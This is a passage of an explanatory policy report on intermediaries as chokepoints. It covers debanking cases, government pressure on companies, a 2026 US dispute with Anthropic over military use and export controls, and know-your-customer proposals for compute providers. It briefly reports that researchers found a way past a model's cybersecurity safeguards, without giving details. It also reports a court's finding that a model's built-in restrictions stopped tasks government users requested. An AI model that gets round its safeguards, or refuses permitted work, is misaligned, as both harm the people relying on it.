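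The Supreme Court applied the rule to a financial regulator in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024). Maria Vullo supervised banks and insurers in New York. In 2017 she began investigating insurers that sold policies through the National Rifle Association (NRA), according to Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides NRA v. Vullo* (2024). After the February 2018 school shooting in Parkland, Florida, she issued guidance telling financial firms to review their links with the NRA and "take prompt actions", as quoted by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. The NRA alleged that she had privately offered to overlook unrelated violations by the insurance market Lloyd's if it stopped insuring gun groups.

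All nine justices held that the NRA had plausibly alleged illegal coercion (SCOTUSblog, *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo*). Some of the insurance broke New York law, and Justice Sonia Sotomayor said Vullo was free to pursue those violations and to criticise the NRA (Deseret News, 2024). But Vullo could not use her power over insurers to punish the NRA for promoting guns.

To tell a request from a threat, courts consider the official's tone, the official's power over the company, whether the company felt threatened, and whether the message mentioned consequences for refusing. Because the official's power counts, a message from a bank's own supervisor can be a threat even if it is worded more mildly than a senator's would have to be.

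The First Amendment protects speech, so the rule gives most businesses little help. A tobacco wholesaler that loses its bank after a regulator's phone call can't easily claim that anyone censored it. The payday lenders who sued the FDIC argued instead that it had denied them due process.

### Proving that the threat worked

Judge Posner noted that an official who threatens a company in order to suppress speech breaks the law even if the company ignores the threat. But a federal court will hear a case only if the defendant caused the plaintiff's harm, or soon will, and a ruling could remedy it. A customer who sues the official therefore needs evidence that the company would not have dropped the customer without the threat.

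Two courts disagreed about why the card networks cut off Backpage. Posner wrote that "the causality is obvious", because the networks had received complaints from private citizens but acted only after Dart's letter. The trial judge, John Tharp, had found a more complicated history in the Northern District of Illinois' *Backpage.com, LLC v. Dart* (2015). American Express had left Backpage's adult section in April without hearing from Dart. Mastercard had raised concerns with Bank Frick, one of Backpage's acquirers, and on 23 June the bank decided to drop the site at the end of July. A Visa executive swore that the company had never felt threatened, although some employees had compared the sheriff's messages to "blackmail".

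Dart can't have caused Bank Frick's decision, which came six days before his letter. But Backpage's other acquirers left within days of the letter, and soon afterwards one asked Visa, and one asked Mastercard, whether it could take the site back, so they probably hadn't wanted to leave. Tharp also found that Visa had hurried because it feared being named at Dart's press conference as the last holdout. That complicates the case further, because an official may lawfully embarrass a company.

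The ruling did not require the networks to resume serving Backpage. Federal authorities seized the site in 2018, and its chief executive pleaded guilty to conspiracy and money laundering. Dart was largely right about Backpage, but the same letter might have worked just as well against an innocent site.

In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), two states and five social media users said that the White House and several federal agencies had pressed platforms to remove posts about Covid-19 and elections. Lower courts ordered officials to stop. The Supreme Court reversed by six votes to three, without deciding whether the officials had coerced anyone, because the plaintiffs had not shown that the pressure caused platforms to remove their posts. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote that the platforms had their own reasons to remove such posts and had begun doing so before much of the pressure. The plaintiffs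 also needed to show that officials were likely to cause them further harm, but much of the pressure had ended by the time they sued.

Suppose a platform removes 100 posts a month about vaccines under its own rules, then 130 a month after officials complain. The complaints probably caused about 30 of those removals. But each author has only a 23% chance of being one of the 30, so none can show that the officials more likely than not caused the removal of their post. Justice Samuel Alito, in dissent, thought that one plaintiff, the health activist Jill Hines, had shown a strong enough link to the officials. Barrett agreed that her case was the strongest but found the link too weak. A business that loses its bank the day after an official's letter has much better evidence that the official caused the loss.

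Even that may not be enough to win damages. In 2025 an appeals court dismissed *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo* again, because officials are immune from damages unless earlier cases had clearly established that their conduct was illegal. The court held that in 2018 it was not clear whether the law barred officials from putting pressure on insurers' business dealings, as opposed to their speech. The Supreme Court's ruling may make this defence harder for later officials to use. The developer of ICEBlock is not seeking damages, so he avoids this problem, but he still has to show why Apple acted.

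### When a company has to serve

A company that drops a customer by its own choice usually breaks no law. Civil-rights laws forbid some refusals, such as turning away borrowers because of their race or religion, but no general federal law protects customers who are refused for their political opinions or an unpopular trade.

A contract can limit an intermediary's freedom to refuse service, as it did in DataCell's case, but the intermediary normally writes the contract and can reserve the right to end it immediately, as Amazon did with Parler.

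Railways, telephone companies and other *common carriers* must serve everyone on fair terms. No general federal law puts banks, card networks, app stores or cloud hosts in this category. In January 2025 a federal appeals court ruled that the communications regulator could not treat even broadband providers as common carriers under existing law.

American competition law usually lets a single company choose its customers, but competitors may break the law if they agree to boycott someone. European law restricts dominant companies more. In 2018 Google refused to let an Italian app for finding electric-car chargers run on Android Auto, its in-car system, and Italy's competition authority later fined it about €102 million. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice held that, because Google had designed Android Auto for other developers to use, such a refusal can be illegal even if the app can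 survive without the system. Google could still refuse for a good reason, such as security. This rule would help an app developer facing a dominant store more than a merchant who can switch banks.

### The reversal in US banking

In August 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Guaranteeing Fair Banking for All Americans*, against "politicized or unlawful debanking". According to Cooley's *OCC Releases Initial Findings From Debanking Review*, the order told regulators to find banks whose policies encouraged them to refuse customers over politics, religion or lawful business, and to take remedial action.

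The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, reported in preliminary findings that the nine largest had restricted nine kinds of customer between 2020 and 2023 (OCC, 2025). These included Arctic oil drillers, coal companies, private prisons, political parties and digital-asset firms. They also included payday lenders, gun makers, tobacco sellers and adult entertainment, all four of which had been on the FDIC's 2011 list. One bank restricted activities that "while not illegal, are contrary to [the bank's] values". But the OCC counted a requirement for extra approval as a restriction, so a restricted customer may still have got its loan.

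The full report, published on 14 October 2026, added individual cases. According to *Top regulator says big banks rejected customers over politics* (Brown, 2026), PNC refused credit to a media company in 2021 after employees objected to its conservative owners. JPMorgan Chase repeatedly denied services to a conservative retailer, and employees later removed references to the retailer's politics from internal records. Capital One turned away abortion-rights groups and a gun-rights group.

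The comptroller, Jonathan Gould, called the report "irrefutable evidence" of discrimination. The report is good evidence that political refusals happen, particularly where employees altered the records. But the OCC reviewed nearly 100,000 complaints and 420,000 pages of documents and still could not measure how common such refusals were, and some of the cases it described did not prove a political motive. Compliance Week's *Banking experts see Trump’s fingerprints on OCC’s ‘debanking’ report* (2026) describes experts who saw political motives in the report itself.

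Regulators have also limited their own powers. A rule from the OCC and the FDIC, published in the Federal Register (2026) and in force since 9 June, forbids them to criticise a bank over reputation risk. Compliance Alliance's *Agencies Issue Final Rule to Prohibit Use of Reputation Risk by Regulators* (2026) defines this as a risk to the bank's public image that isn't clearly and directly related to its financial or operational condition. The agencies also may not require or encourage a bank to close an account because of the customer's political or religious views, or solely because the customer's lawful business is politically unpopular. They said their reputation ratings had not helped to predict bank failures once they took ordinary financial ratings into account.

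The rule would have barred the FDIC from telling banks to leave payday lending just because officials disliked it. But it doesn't bind the Justice Department, which sent the Operation Choke Point subpoenas, or state and local officials such as Vullo and Dart. According to the Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor (2026), the Federal Reserve proposed a similar rule in February 2026. In June, the Fed joined the other two agencies in removing reputation risk from 15 joint guidance documents. A later administration could reverse these changes.

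Banks may still consider their own reputations, but refusing a customer now carries more risk. The OCC considers "politicized or unlawful debanking" when it reviews a bank's licence applications and rates the bank's service to its community. Gould doubts that banks' own reforms will be enough, and the agency is considering further changes, according to *OCC Report Finds All Nine Largest National Banks Had Debanking Policies* (2026). The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has also promised to act against discriminatory debanking, which may test the limits of its authority, according to Law360's *CFPB's Debanking Push Puts Enforcement Reset To The Test*.

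### Would a duty to serve help?

Some states have gone further and restricted banks' right to refuse customers. A Florida law forbids financial institutions to deny service over political opinions, Courthouse News reports. A 2024 Tennessee law bars refusals based on factors a bank can't quantify. Supporters of such laws argue that a business can hardly operate without a bank account, so access to one shouldn't depend on a banker's opinion of its politics or trade. The OCC found that large banks "largely lacked clear and measurable standards" for judging reputation, which supports this argument.

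The Cato Institute replies that these laws address the wrong problem. It argues that most debanking results from government pressure, including the cost of complying with anti-money-laundering law. Suppose a restaurant owner deposits $9,800 in cash every Monday. Banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, so the bank may suspect the owner of deliberately staying under that limit and file a suspicious activity report, which it cannot legally disclose to the owner. Like an acquirer with a risky merchant, the bank may find it cheaper to close the account than to risk a fine.

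Cato cites a Reuters review of 8,361 complaints about account closures, only 35 of which mentioned "politics", "religion", "conservative" or "Christian". This suggests that political closures are rare, but customers who don't know why their bank dropped them can't give the reason in a complaint. The OCC's later cases also weaken Cato's claim that political debanking is "almost nonexistent". Cato counts a closure as governmental if anti-money-laundering costs caused it, even if no official requested it, so its conclusion depends partly on its definitions. But Cato is probably right that government is the main cause of closures, since the penalties under anti-money-laundering law apply to every account, while few customers are politically controversial.

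The Trump Organization's suit against Capital One depends on the same question. In March 2021, two months after Trump's supporters attacked the Capitol, the bank said it would close hundreds of the company's accounts in June. It gave no explanation, according to Banking Dive's account of the complaint. The company sued in March 2025, alleging that the bank wanted to distance itself from Trump's politics.

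A judge dismissed the suit on 20 March 2026 but allowed the company to gather evidence and refile. Insurance Journal (2026) reported that he found the complaint "deficient", although it contained "just enough" to suggest a political motive. The company filed a new complaint in July.

Capital One answered on 31 July that it had closed the Trump Organization's accounts, about 385 of them, after a months-long anti-money-laundering review. Michigan Public's *Capital One says it closed Trump Organization accounts over money-laundering concerns* (2026) reports that the bank also relied on its contract, which let it close an account "at any time, for any or no reason". The bank added that secrecy law would have prevented it from disclosing its findings. The Trump Organization says the bank invented the money-laundering explanation afterwards, and in August it opposed dismissal of the case, as Law360's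 *Trump Says Capital One Accounts Case Shouldn't Be Tossed* reported. No ruling on the new complaint had been reported by late 2026.

The bank's silence in 2021 fits both explanations, because the law would have required it to keep any suspicious activity report secret, and a bank with a political motive would also have wanted to say nothing. The review's start date would be better evidence. If the review began well before the attack on the Capitol, politics is much less likely to have prompted it. But the bank could win on the terms of its contract without the court deciding why it closed the accounts.

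A duty to serve would make the bank's motive matter more, but it would still need an exception for suspected crime. France has had such a duty since 1984. If a person or company based in France has no bank account and a bank refuses to open one, the central bank can choose a bank that must do so. The chosen bank can still close the account if it has reason to suspect that the customer is deliberately using it for illegal purposes. The duty covers only basic services, so a French business in Civitai's position could get a bank account this way, but not a card processor.

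## What happened when the US government moved against a frontier lab in 2026?

In February 2026 the US defence secretary declared that no military contractor could do business with Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models. As worded, this covered Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but all three kept selling Claude to customers other than the Defense Department. In June the Commerce Department barred foreigners from two new Claude models. It sent the order directly to Anthropic, which turned the models off for everyone the same evening.

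### The dispute over military use

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024 under terms that barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

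The department argued that a supplier should not decide how the armed forces use a lawful tool. Officials said that mass surveillance of Americans was already illegal and that internal policy already limited autonomous weapons. CBS News' *Hegseth declares Anthropic a supply chain risk* reports that they offered to acknowledge those rules in writing. Anthropic replied that other wording in the offer would let the department ignore these safeguards. It also argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that lawmakers had not anticipated when they wrote existing law.

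The department reasonably worried about depending on a supplier that might object to an operation. But it could address this by buying from another supplier, and Anthropic had repeatedly offered to help it switch.

On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a *supply-chain risk*, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage military systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without restrictions. Together, the threats implied that Claude was both a danger to national security and essential to it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused on 26 February.

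### The post and the formal designation

At 3:47 pm on 27 February, before Hegseth's deadline had passed, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was directing his department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He added that no contractor, supplier or partner of the US military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Neither post cited any legal authority, as the lawyers Mortlock, Mosman and Levine (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic Designated a “Supply Chain Risk”*.

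The formal letter, which reached Anthropic on 4 March, was much narrower. It relied on section 3252, which lets the secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive military computer systems. Hegseth made a second designation under a 2018 supply-chain security law. Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026) describes this as the first time the government had applied the label to an American company.

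Under Hegseth's post, a contractor such as Amazon could not use Claude in a system it runs for the army, sell Claude to a hospital, or rent Anthropic the chips to train its next model. The formal designation covered only the army system, because section 3252 gives the secretary no power over a contractor's unrelated business. If Amazon and Google had obeyed the post literally, Anthropic would have lost computing power as well as customers, which could have decided its future.

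Hegseth never withdrew the post. No law backed it, but companies still had some reason to follow it. The department has wide freedom to choose its contractors, and could have punished a company that ignored the post by quietly giving its next contract to someone else.

### What the cloud companies kept selling

Microsoft gave the fullest response, saying on 5 March that its lawyers had studied the designation and concluded that Claude could "remain available to our customers – other than the Department of War". Gold reported in *Anthropic says the Pentagon's supply chain risk label will have less business impact* that Google and Amazon made similar statements about all work outside the department. Amodei read the designation the same way.

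Microsoft kept Claude in its office software, in its programming service GitHub and in Foundry, where businesses build their own AI tools. Google kept selling it through Vertex AI, and Amazon through Bedrock and GovCloud, according to The Decoder's *Despite Pentagon ban, Google, AWS, and Microsoft stick with Anthropic's AI models*. GovCloud is Amazon's service for government work, so Amazon evidently thought the designation still allowed it to sell Claude to at least some public bodies.

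All three companies spoke after the narrower letter arrived. They were interpreting a legal document, which is easier than openly defying a cabinet secretary. In the six days between the post and their statements, none appears to have stopped selling Claude, but none publicly rejected the post either.

Other contractors were more cautious. Lockheed Martin said it would follow the president's and the department's direction and look to other suppliers (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026, *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as 'supply chain risk'*). It expected "minimal impacts" because it did not depend on any one AI company. Another of Anthropic's business partners replaced Claude on a contract with the Food and Drug Administration, a non-military agency. More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it.

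Lockheed and the cloud companies had different things to lose. Lockheed depends heavily on military contracts and could replace Claude cheaply. The cloud companies sold Claude to many civilian customers, and Amazon and Google were also close partners of Anthropic. They could limit their risk by keeping Claude out of defence work, which cost them only part of their Claude sales.

### Two courts, two rulings

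On 9 March Anthropic sued in two courts, because Hegseth had used two statutes. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the president's order, Hegseth's post and the section 3252 designation on 26 March. The D.C. Circuit refused on 8 April to suspend the designation under the 2018 law. The country was at war with Iran, and the judges saw only a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", according to MeriTalk. So military contractors still could not use Claude on defence contracts. The department reviewed that designation and confirmed it in early June (Miller, 2026, *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told*).

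On 27 August, Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim. By then the department had conceded that no statute authorised Hegseth's ban on all commercial activity. Anthropic also had an easier case to prove than ICEBlock's developer, because Hegseth had published his demand and federal agencies had dropped Claude within hours, citing the president.

The department's case for the designation rested on a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the official negotiating the contract. Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. But undisputed evidence showed that Anthropic could not access a model once the department had installed it. The department then argued that Anthropic might tamper with a future version. Lin replied that the department tests each new version and decides whether to install it.

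Lin concluded that officials had punished Anthropic for criticising them, which violated the First Amendment. Michael had written that the risk increased when Anthropic began "engaging in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". A day after the designation, he emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." It is hard to believe that he thought Anthropic was a saboteur. Lin also found that the department should have let Anthropic answer the accusations first and had skipped steps the statute requires. Her ruling left the department free to stop buying Claude.

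The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result on 25 September, when it upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department had "ample support" for seeing Claude as a national-security risk. According to *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026), the majority noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing tasks government users requested. The majority held that the department had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because of the company's views on regulating AI. It also found that Anthropic had received prompt notice and a fair chance to respond.

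Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She had already criticised Hegseth's decision at the hearing in May, where Katsas worried that Claude "might not work in ways the government wants it to work", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. That concern is fair, but it isn't specific to Anthropic. In California the department conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hard to inspect.

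Both rulings can stand, because they concern different designations under different laws. The judges disagreed more directly about motive, and there is evidence for both views. Hegseth's ultimatum was about a contract term, as the D.C. majority held. But his post also attacked Anthropic's "sanctimonious rhetoric", and Michael's memo complained about the company's dealings with the press. The contract dispute explains why the department stopped buying Claude, but not why Hegseth tried to stop other companies from dealing with Anthropic on unrelated business.

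On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. For now, contractors may not use Claude on defence work, but the cloud companies may sell it to other customers. Microsoft's lawyers reached roughly the same conclusion in March.

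### The June export-control order

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model that is unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted organisations that defend computer systems.

At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control directive from the Commerce Department. It barred all foreign nationals from both models, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter gave no details of the government's security concern. Anthropic understood from officials that the government had learned of a way around some of Fable 5's cybersecurity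 safeguards.

Anthropic obeyed but objected that the method exposed only minor weaknesses, which other public models could also find, and that applying the same standard to every company would stop nearly all new releases. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process set out in statute.

The order applied only to foreigners, but Anthropic couldn't reliably check users' nationality right away, so it turned off both models for everyone and left its older models running. Banks reason similarly when they refuse a whole industry because they can't cheaply tell honest merchants from dishonest ones. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised other AI developers to consider whether they need a way to check nationality.

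Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reported that some observers saw the order as further punishment for Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon, while others thought the company had invited it by advertising how dangerous its technology was. The government lifted the order after Anthropic had dealt with the reported method, which suggests that security was at least part of the government's motive. But the department could have asked for the same fix without cutting off every foreign user, including Anthropic's own researchers.

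### The terms of the return

The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again from 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that Anthropic no longer needed an export licence. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in exchange Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, to help write standards for later models, and to tell the government about any malicious use it found.

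Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) lists more detailed commitments. Government testers would get early access to important new models and their safeguards, and Anthropic would provide staff and computing power for joint research. Some of this continued earlier work, so it is unclear how much resulted from the order. Still, the government stopped denying access and gained more information, the other kind of power Farrell and Newman think a hub can provide.

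Anthropic also trained a new filter, which it said blocked the reported method in over 99% of cases. The filter also refused harmless programming requests from ordinary users more often. Anthropic said government researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong.

Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's website, apps and developer service on 1 July. Anthropic said it would restore access through Amazon, Google and Microsoft "as quickly as possible". All three now offer a later version, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

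### Amazon's reported role

Soon after the order, Reuters reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, was among tech leaders who had raised security concerns about Anthropic's most advanced models with senior officials that week. The report, which The Straits Times published as *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government’s crackdown* (2026), relied on one unnamed person, and Amazon did not immediately comment. It did not quote that person as saying that Jassy had asked for the order or that his conversations had caused it.

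Anthropic's own account provides firmer evidence about Amazon's researchers. On 12 June, Anthropic said it believed the order was based on a report it had reviewed. On 30 June, it wrote that the order came after the government learned of a report in which Amazon's researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon's research therefore probably contributed to the decision. Anthropic did not say who gave the report to the government, and nothing public shows that Jassy discussed it with officials.

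Amazon's motive is also unknown. It sold Anthropic's models, and the order cut off its access to two of them, so it had a commercial reason to keep them available. It could also have been sincerely concerned about security without wanting the government to go so far. Amazon later worked with Anthropic and the government to review the report, and joined Anthropic, Microsoft and Google in drafting a common scale for rating how serious such flaws are.

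If Amazon did pass the report on, it acted as what Kraakman called a whistleblower. But its researchers found the flaw by testing Fable 5, as another skilled user could have done, and apparently not by monitoring what Anthropic did in Amazon's data centres. The episode is therefore weak evidence that a compute provider can detect dangerous work by watching its customers.

### Why the government went to the lab

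The cloud companies did not cut Anthropic off in either episode. In February Hegseth made a demand that no law supported, and the companies followed the narrower designation instead. In June the government sent a binding order to Anthropic, which could withdraw the models everywhere at once. An order to Amazon alone would have left them available through Google, Microsoft and Anthropic itself. This fits Kraakman's view that there is little reason to involve a gatekeeper when the law can reach the main party directly.

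The cloud companies' response in March doesn't show that they would resist stronger pressure. Within a week they had a formal letter that let them keep most of their business with Anthropic, and within a month a judge had suspended the wider ban. Hegseth is not known to have threatened any of them with the loss of a particular contract, though officials may have said more in private. No official is known to have specifically asked a cloud company to stop renting chips to Anthropic, so the most damaging kind of cut-off remains untested.

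Anthropic was also an unusual customer. Investors had recently valued it at $965 billion, according to Kahn, and it could afford to fight the government in two courts. A small lab with one supplier and no large partners might have lost its service before a judge heard the case. Both episodes involved the same administration, which was already in conflict with Anthropic, so we can't infer from them how often governments will act against AI companies or how they would treat a company they favored.

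In June Anthropic complied with the government's order within hours, so officials had no need to go to its suppliers. If a lab refused such an order, or was based beyond the reach of American law, officials would have a much stronger reason to turn to the cloud companies.

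## What does the record predict for compute providers?

Compute providers will probably obey a binding order to cut off any customer, even a frontier lab. They are unlikely to drop a large lab just because an official asks them to or their own staff think its work is dangerous. Identity checks will probably stop careful providers from renting large numbers of chips to companies they know to be Chinese, but some of those companies will find less careful providers.

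### Checking who the customer is

Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed that the US government make compute providers check their customers as banks do. A *know-your-customer* (KYC) rule requires a business to verify who its customers are and, in some versions, to report what they do. Under this scheme, a corporate customer would have to prove that it was incorporated, name its directors and owners, and say broadly what it wanted the chips for. The provider would check the answers against government registries and lists of restricted companies. It would report customers who matched a "high-risk" profile, and the government could tell it to stop serving a customer that broke the rules.

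The scheme would start at roughly the amount of computing used to train a leading model of 2023, such as OpenAI's GPT-4. Providers charge by the chip-hour, so they can work out the amount from their own bills. If a company rents 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips and each does 400 trillion useful operations a second, together they do about 3.5 × 10²³ operations a day. GPT-4's training took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations by outside estimates, a total the company would reach after 58 days. Egan and Heim suggest warnings at 50% and 80% of the threshold, which would come after 29 and 46 days. If the provider had not completed its checks by day 58, it would have to cut off the company's access.

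Few customers would come near the threshold by accident. Egan and Heim expect most to use far less or far more. An order of that size costs tens of millions of dollars and usually goes through a sales team.

### What each role requires the provider to know

Heim and colleagues gave compute providers four roles, which require very different amounts of knowledge about the customer.

*Securing* systems requires the least of a provider, which can protect its buildings, hardware and network from model theft without knowing what the model does. Heim and colleagues thought existing protection was good enough against opportunistic thieves but not against well-funded experts.

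*Record keeping* requires providers to record the customer's identity, the type and number of chips, and the hours of use. Providers already hold most of this for billing. A government could consult the records after an accident to find out who built the system responsible.

*Verification* means checking what the customer says. A company might claim to be training several small models when it is training one large one. The provider can probably tell large-scale training from running a finished model, because the two make different demands on the chips and the network between them. It can also estimate the number of operations. But it can't tell what data went into the model or whether the customer tested it for dangerous abilities, unless it looks at the customer's code and data. Heim and colleagues hope that *confidential computing* will eventually let customers prove such facts without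 revealing anything else.

*Enforcement* means restricting or refusing service. To close an account, the provider only needs to know whose it is. To block one dangerous model without stopping the customer's other work, it would need to know which chips were running that model. Heim and colleagues say that providers can't yet tell this without inspecting the customer's code or data.

A provider can therefore see that a customer is training a very large model but not whether the model is dangerous, whereas an acquirer can at least visit a merchant's website.

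### The law in late 2026

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify their foreign customers and report any that trained highly capable AI models. The reporting duty came from an order by President Biden that President Trump revoked a year later. The identity checks also rested on a 2021 order, but Commerce doesn't appear to have issued a final rule. American cloud companies cannot legally serve people under sanctions, but they still seem to have no general duty to verify their customers' identities.

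Export law left a larger gap. The Commerce Department advised in 2009 and 2014 that selling computing power through the cloud is not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not legally buy an advanced chip could therefore rent the same chip in Malaysia. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from an AI policy think tank, cites reports that Chinese companies could be renting the equivalent of 670,000 H100s, which would increase China's supply of advanced computing by about 60%.

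On 19 November 2026 the Commerce Department narrowed the gap with an interim final rule, which takes effect before public comment. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to supply advanced chips to an overseas data centre if the supplier knows the centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. A data centre that starts serving such companies later also needs a licence. Centres already serving them have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get one or "face future export restrictions". The rule exempts the recommendation systems that online shops and social networks use.

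Computing power counts as significant under the new rule above 12 million units of *total processing performance*, a measure of chip capability, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is about 760 H100s. It applies to how many chips a data centre provides at once, while Egan and Heim's threshold counts operations over time. A Chinese company using 700 H100s could stay under the new limit indefinitely, but would need more than two years to match the computation used to train GPT-4.

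Commerce still holds that cloud access is not an export. It regulates the chips and uses that control to influence what data centres do. Similarly, Mastercard has no contract with merchants, so it fines their acquirers. An American official may have no direct authority over a data centre in Malaysia, but the centre needs more American chips. The rule also requires chip exporters and data centres to investigate who owns their customers, which creates a know-your-customer duty for part of the market.

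The rule does not appear to cover a Chinese company that rents chips inside the United States, because those chips never leave the country. The Remote Access Security Act would give the Commerce Department explicit power over remote access wherever the chips are. According to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*, the House passed the bill 369 to 22 on 12 January 2026. It then went to the Senate Banking Committee.

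The Act had made little visible progress by late 2026. In July, Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) reported that the Act was still waiting for a Senate vote and that an earlier version had stalled in the Senate. Congress could add the Act to the annual defence bill, but the Office of Senator Banks' *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a July news report on the senator's website, named three other chip bills as likely additions and did not mention this one. In mid-November, International Business Times' *Chinese AI Firms Rush to Secure Nvidia Computing Power Overseas* (2026) still described the Act as having passed only the House.

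The two chambers also disagree about the Act's scope. The U.S. Senate's *Remote Access Security Act* (2025) applies only to rented computing infrastructure and to customers linked to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. Commerce would have to find a serious risk, such as training a model that makes biological weapons easier to build, and its new power would expire after ten years. The House text covers all foreign persons and seems to include finished software. IAPS warns that this could let Commerce control access to American AI models as well as chips.

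The Cloud Security Act, a separate bill from June 2026, would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). It would make providers whistleblowers in Kraakman's sense, without requiring them to refuse service to anyone.

### How compute compares with cards, apps and domains

| | Card payments | App stores | Domain names | Compute |
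|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of suppliers | Two dominant networks, many acquirers | One on US iPhones, several on Android | Hundreds of registrars | Many for small jobs, few for frontier training |
| Time to switch | Five months for Civitai | No substitute on a US iPhone | Often the same day | Days for a small job, probably months for a large one |
| Customer size | Mostly small | Mostly small, some very large | Mostly small | Mostly small, but a few labs spend billions |
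| Shared ownership | Rare | Rare | Rare | Common between large providers and labs |
| Can the supplier see a breach? | Usually, on the merchant's site | Usually, in the app | Usually, on the website | It sees who and how much, but rarely what |
| Legal duty to refuse | Sanctions and illegal sales | Local laws, sanctions | Court orders, sanctions, ICANN's abuse rules | Sanctions and, since November 2026, some Chinese use |

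For a small customer, the compute market looks most like the market for domain names. A start-up that needs eight chips for a week can rent them from dozens of companies, so a single provider's refusal does very little to stop it.

A frontier lab has far fewer providers to choose from. It needs tens of thousands of chips close together, and Egan and Heim note that chips are so scarce that customers have to reserve even a few thousand in advance. They estimated in 2023 that between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide had enough electricity for a large training run, but only a minority of those held AI chips, and American technology companies owned most of them. By that measure, compute is a stronger chokepoint than bank lending, where firms cut off during Operation Choke Point could turn to 19 other large banks.

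But the lab is also much harder to refuse. Mastercard loses little when it drops one merchant, while a cloud company may have built data centres for a single lab and own part of it. Long contracts stop the lab from leaving quickly, but a provider that ends the relationship also gives up years of income.

The most serious weakness in the comparison with banks is that some labs also run their own data centres. Heim and colleagues want the same duties to apply to a company's internal use, so that no company can avoid them by claiming it isn't a customer. That would preserve the records, but the company would be checking itself, and a bank's report on a client is useful partly because the bank is a separate party. For a lab that owns its chips, KYC is just self-reporting, and the government might as well regulate the lab directly.

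Suppliers acting together could make compute a stronger chokepoint than banking. Using the same invented odds as the earlier banking example, if a lab has five possible suppliers and each has an independent 20% chance of accepting it, the lab has a 67% chance of finding one. If a shared warning cuts each supplier's chance of accepting to 2%, the lab's chance falls to about 10%.

Egan and Heim want providers to share some information, because a customer could otherwise split a large job among several companies and stay below the threshold at each. American competition law may restrict this, but Egan and Heim point out that US authorities have said a well-designed scheme for sharing cyberattack warnings was unlikely to be a problem, and that software can let two companies compare customer lists and learn only which names appear on both. Such a system could catch evasion while leaving each provider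 to decide whom to refuse. If providers also agreed on whom to refuse, they would have a private licensing system for frontier AI, and a rejected lab would have even less chance of a hearing than a merchant on Mastercard's list.

### Objections to monitoring

The proposals have drawn objections about privacy. An AI lab's code and data are among its most valuable secrets, and cloud companies compete by promising not to look at them. Egan and Heim accept that intrusive checks would provoke a backlash and could push customers towards foreign providers, so their scheme relies on identities and chip-hours. This addresses most of the privacy objections, but under the scheme a dangerous training run looks the same as a harmless one of the same size.

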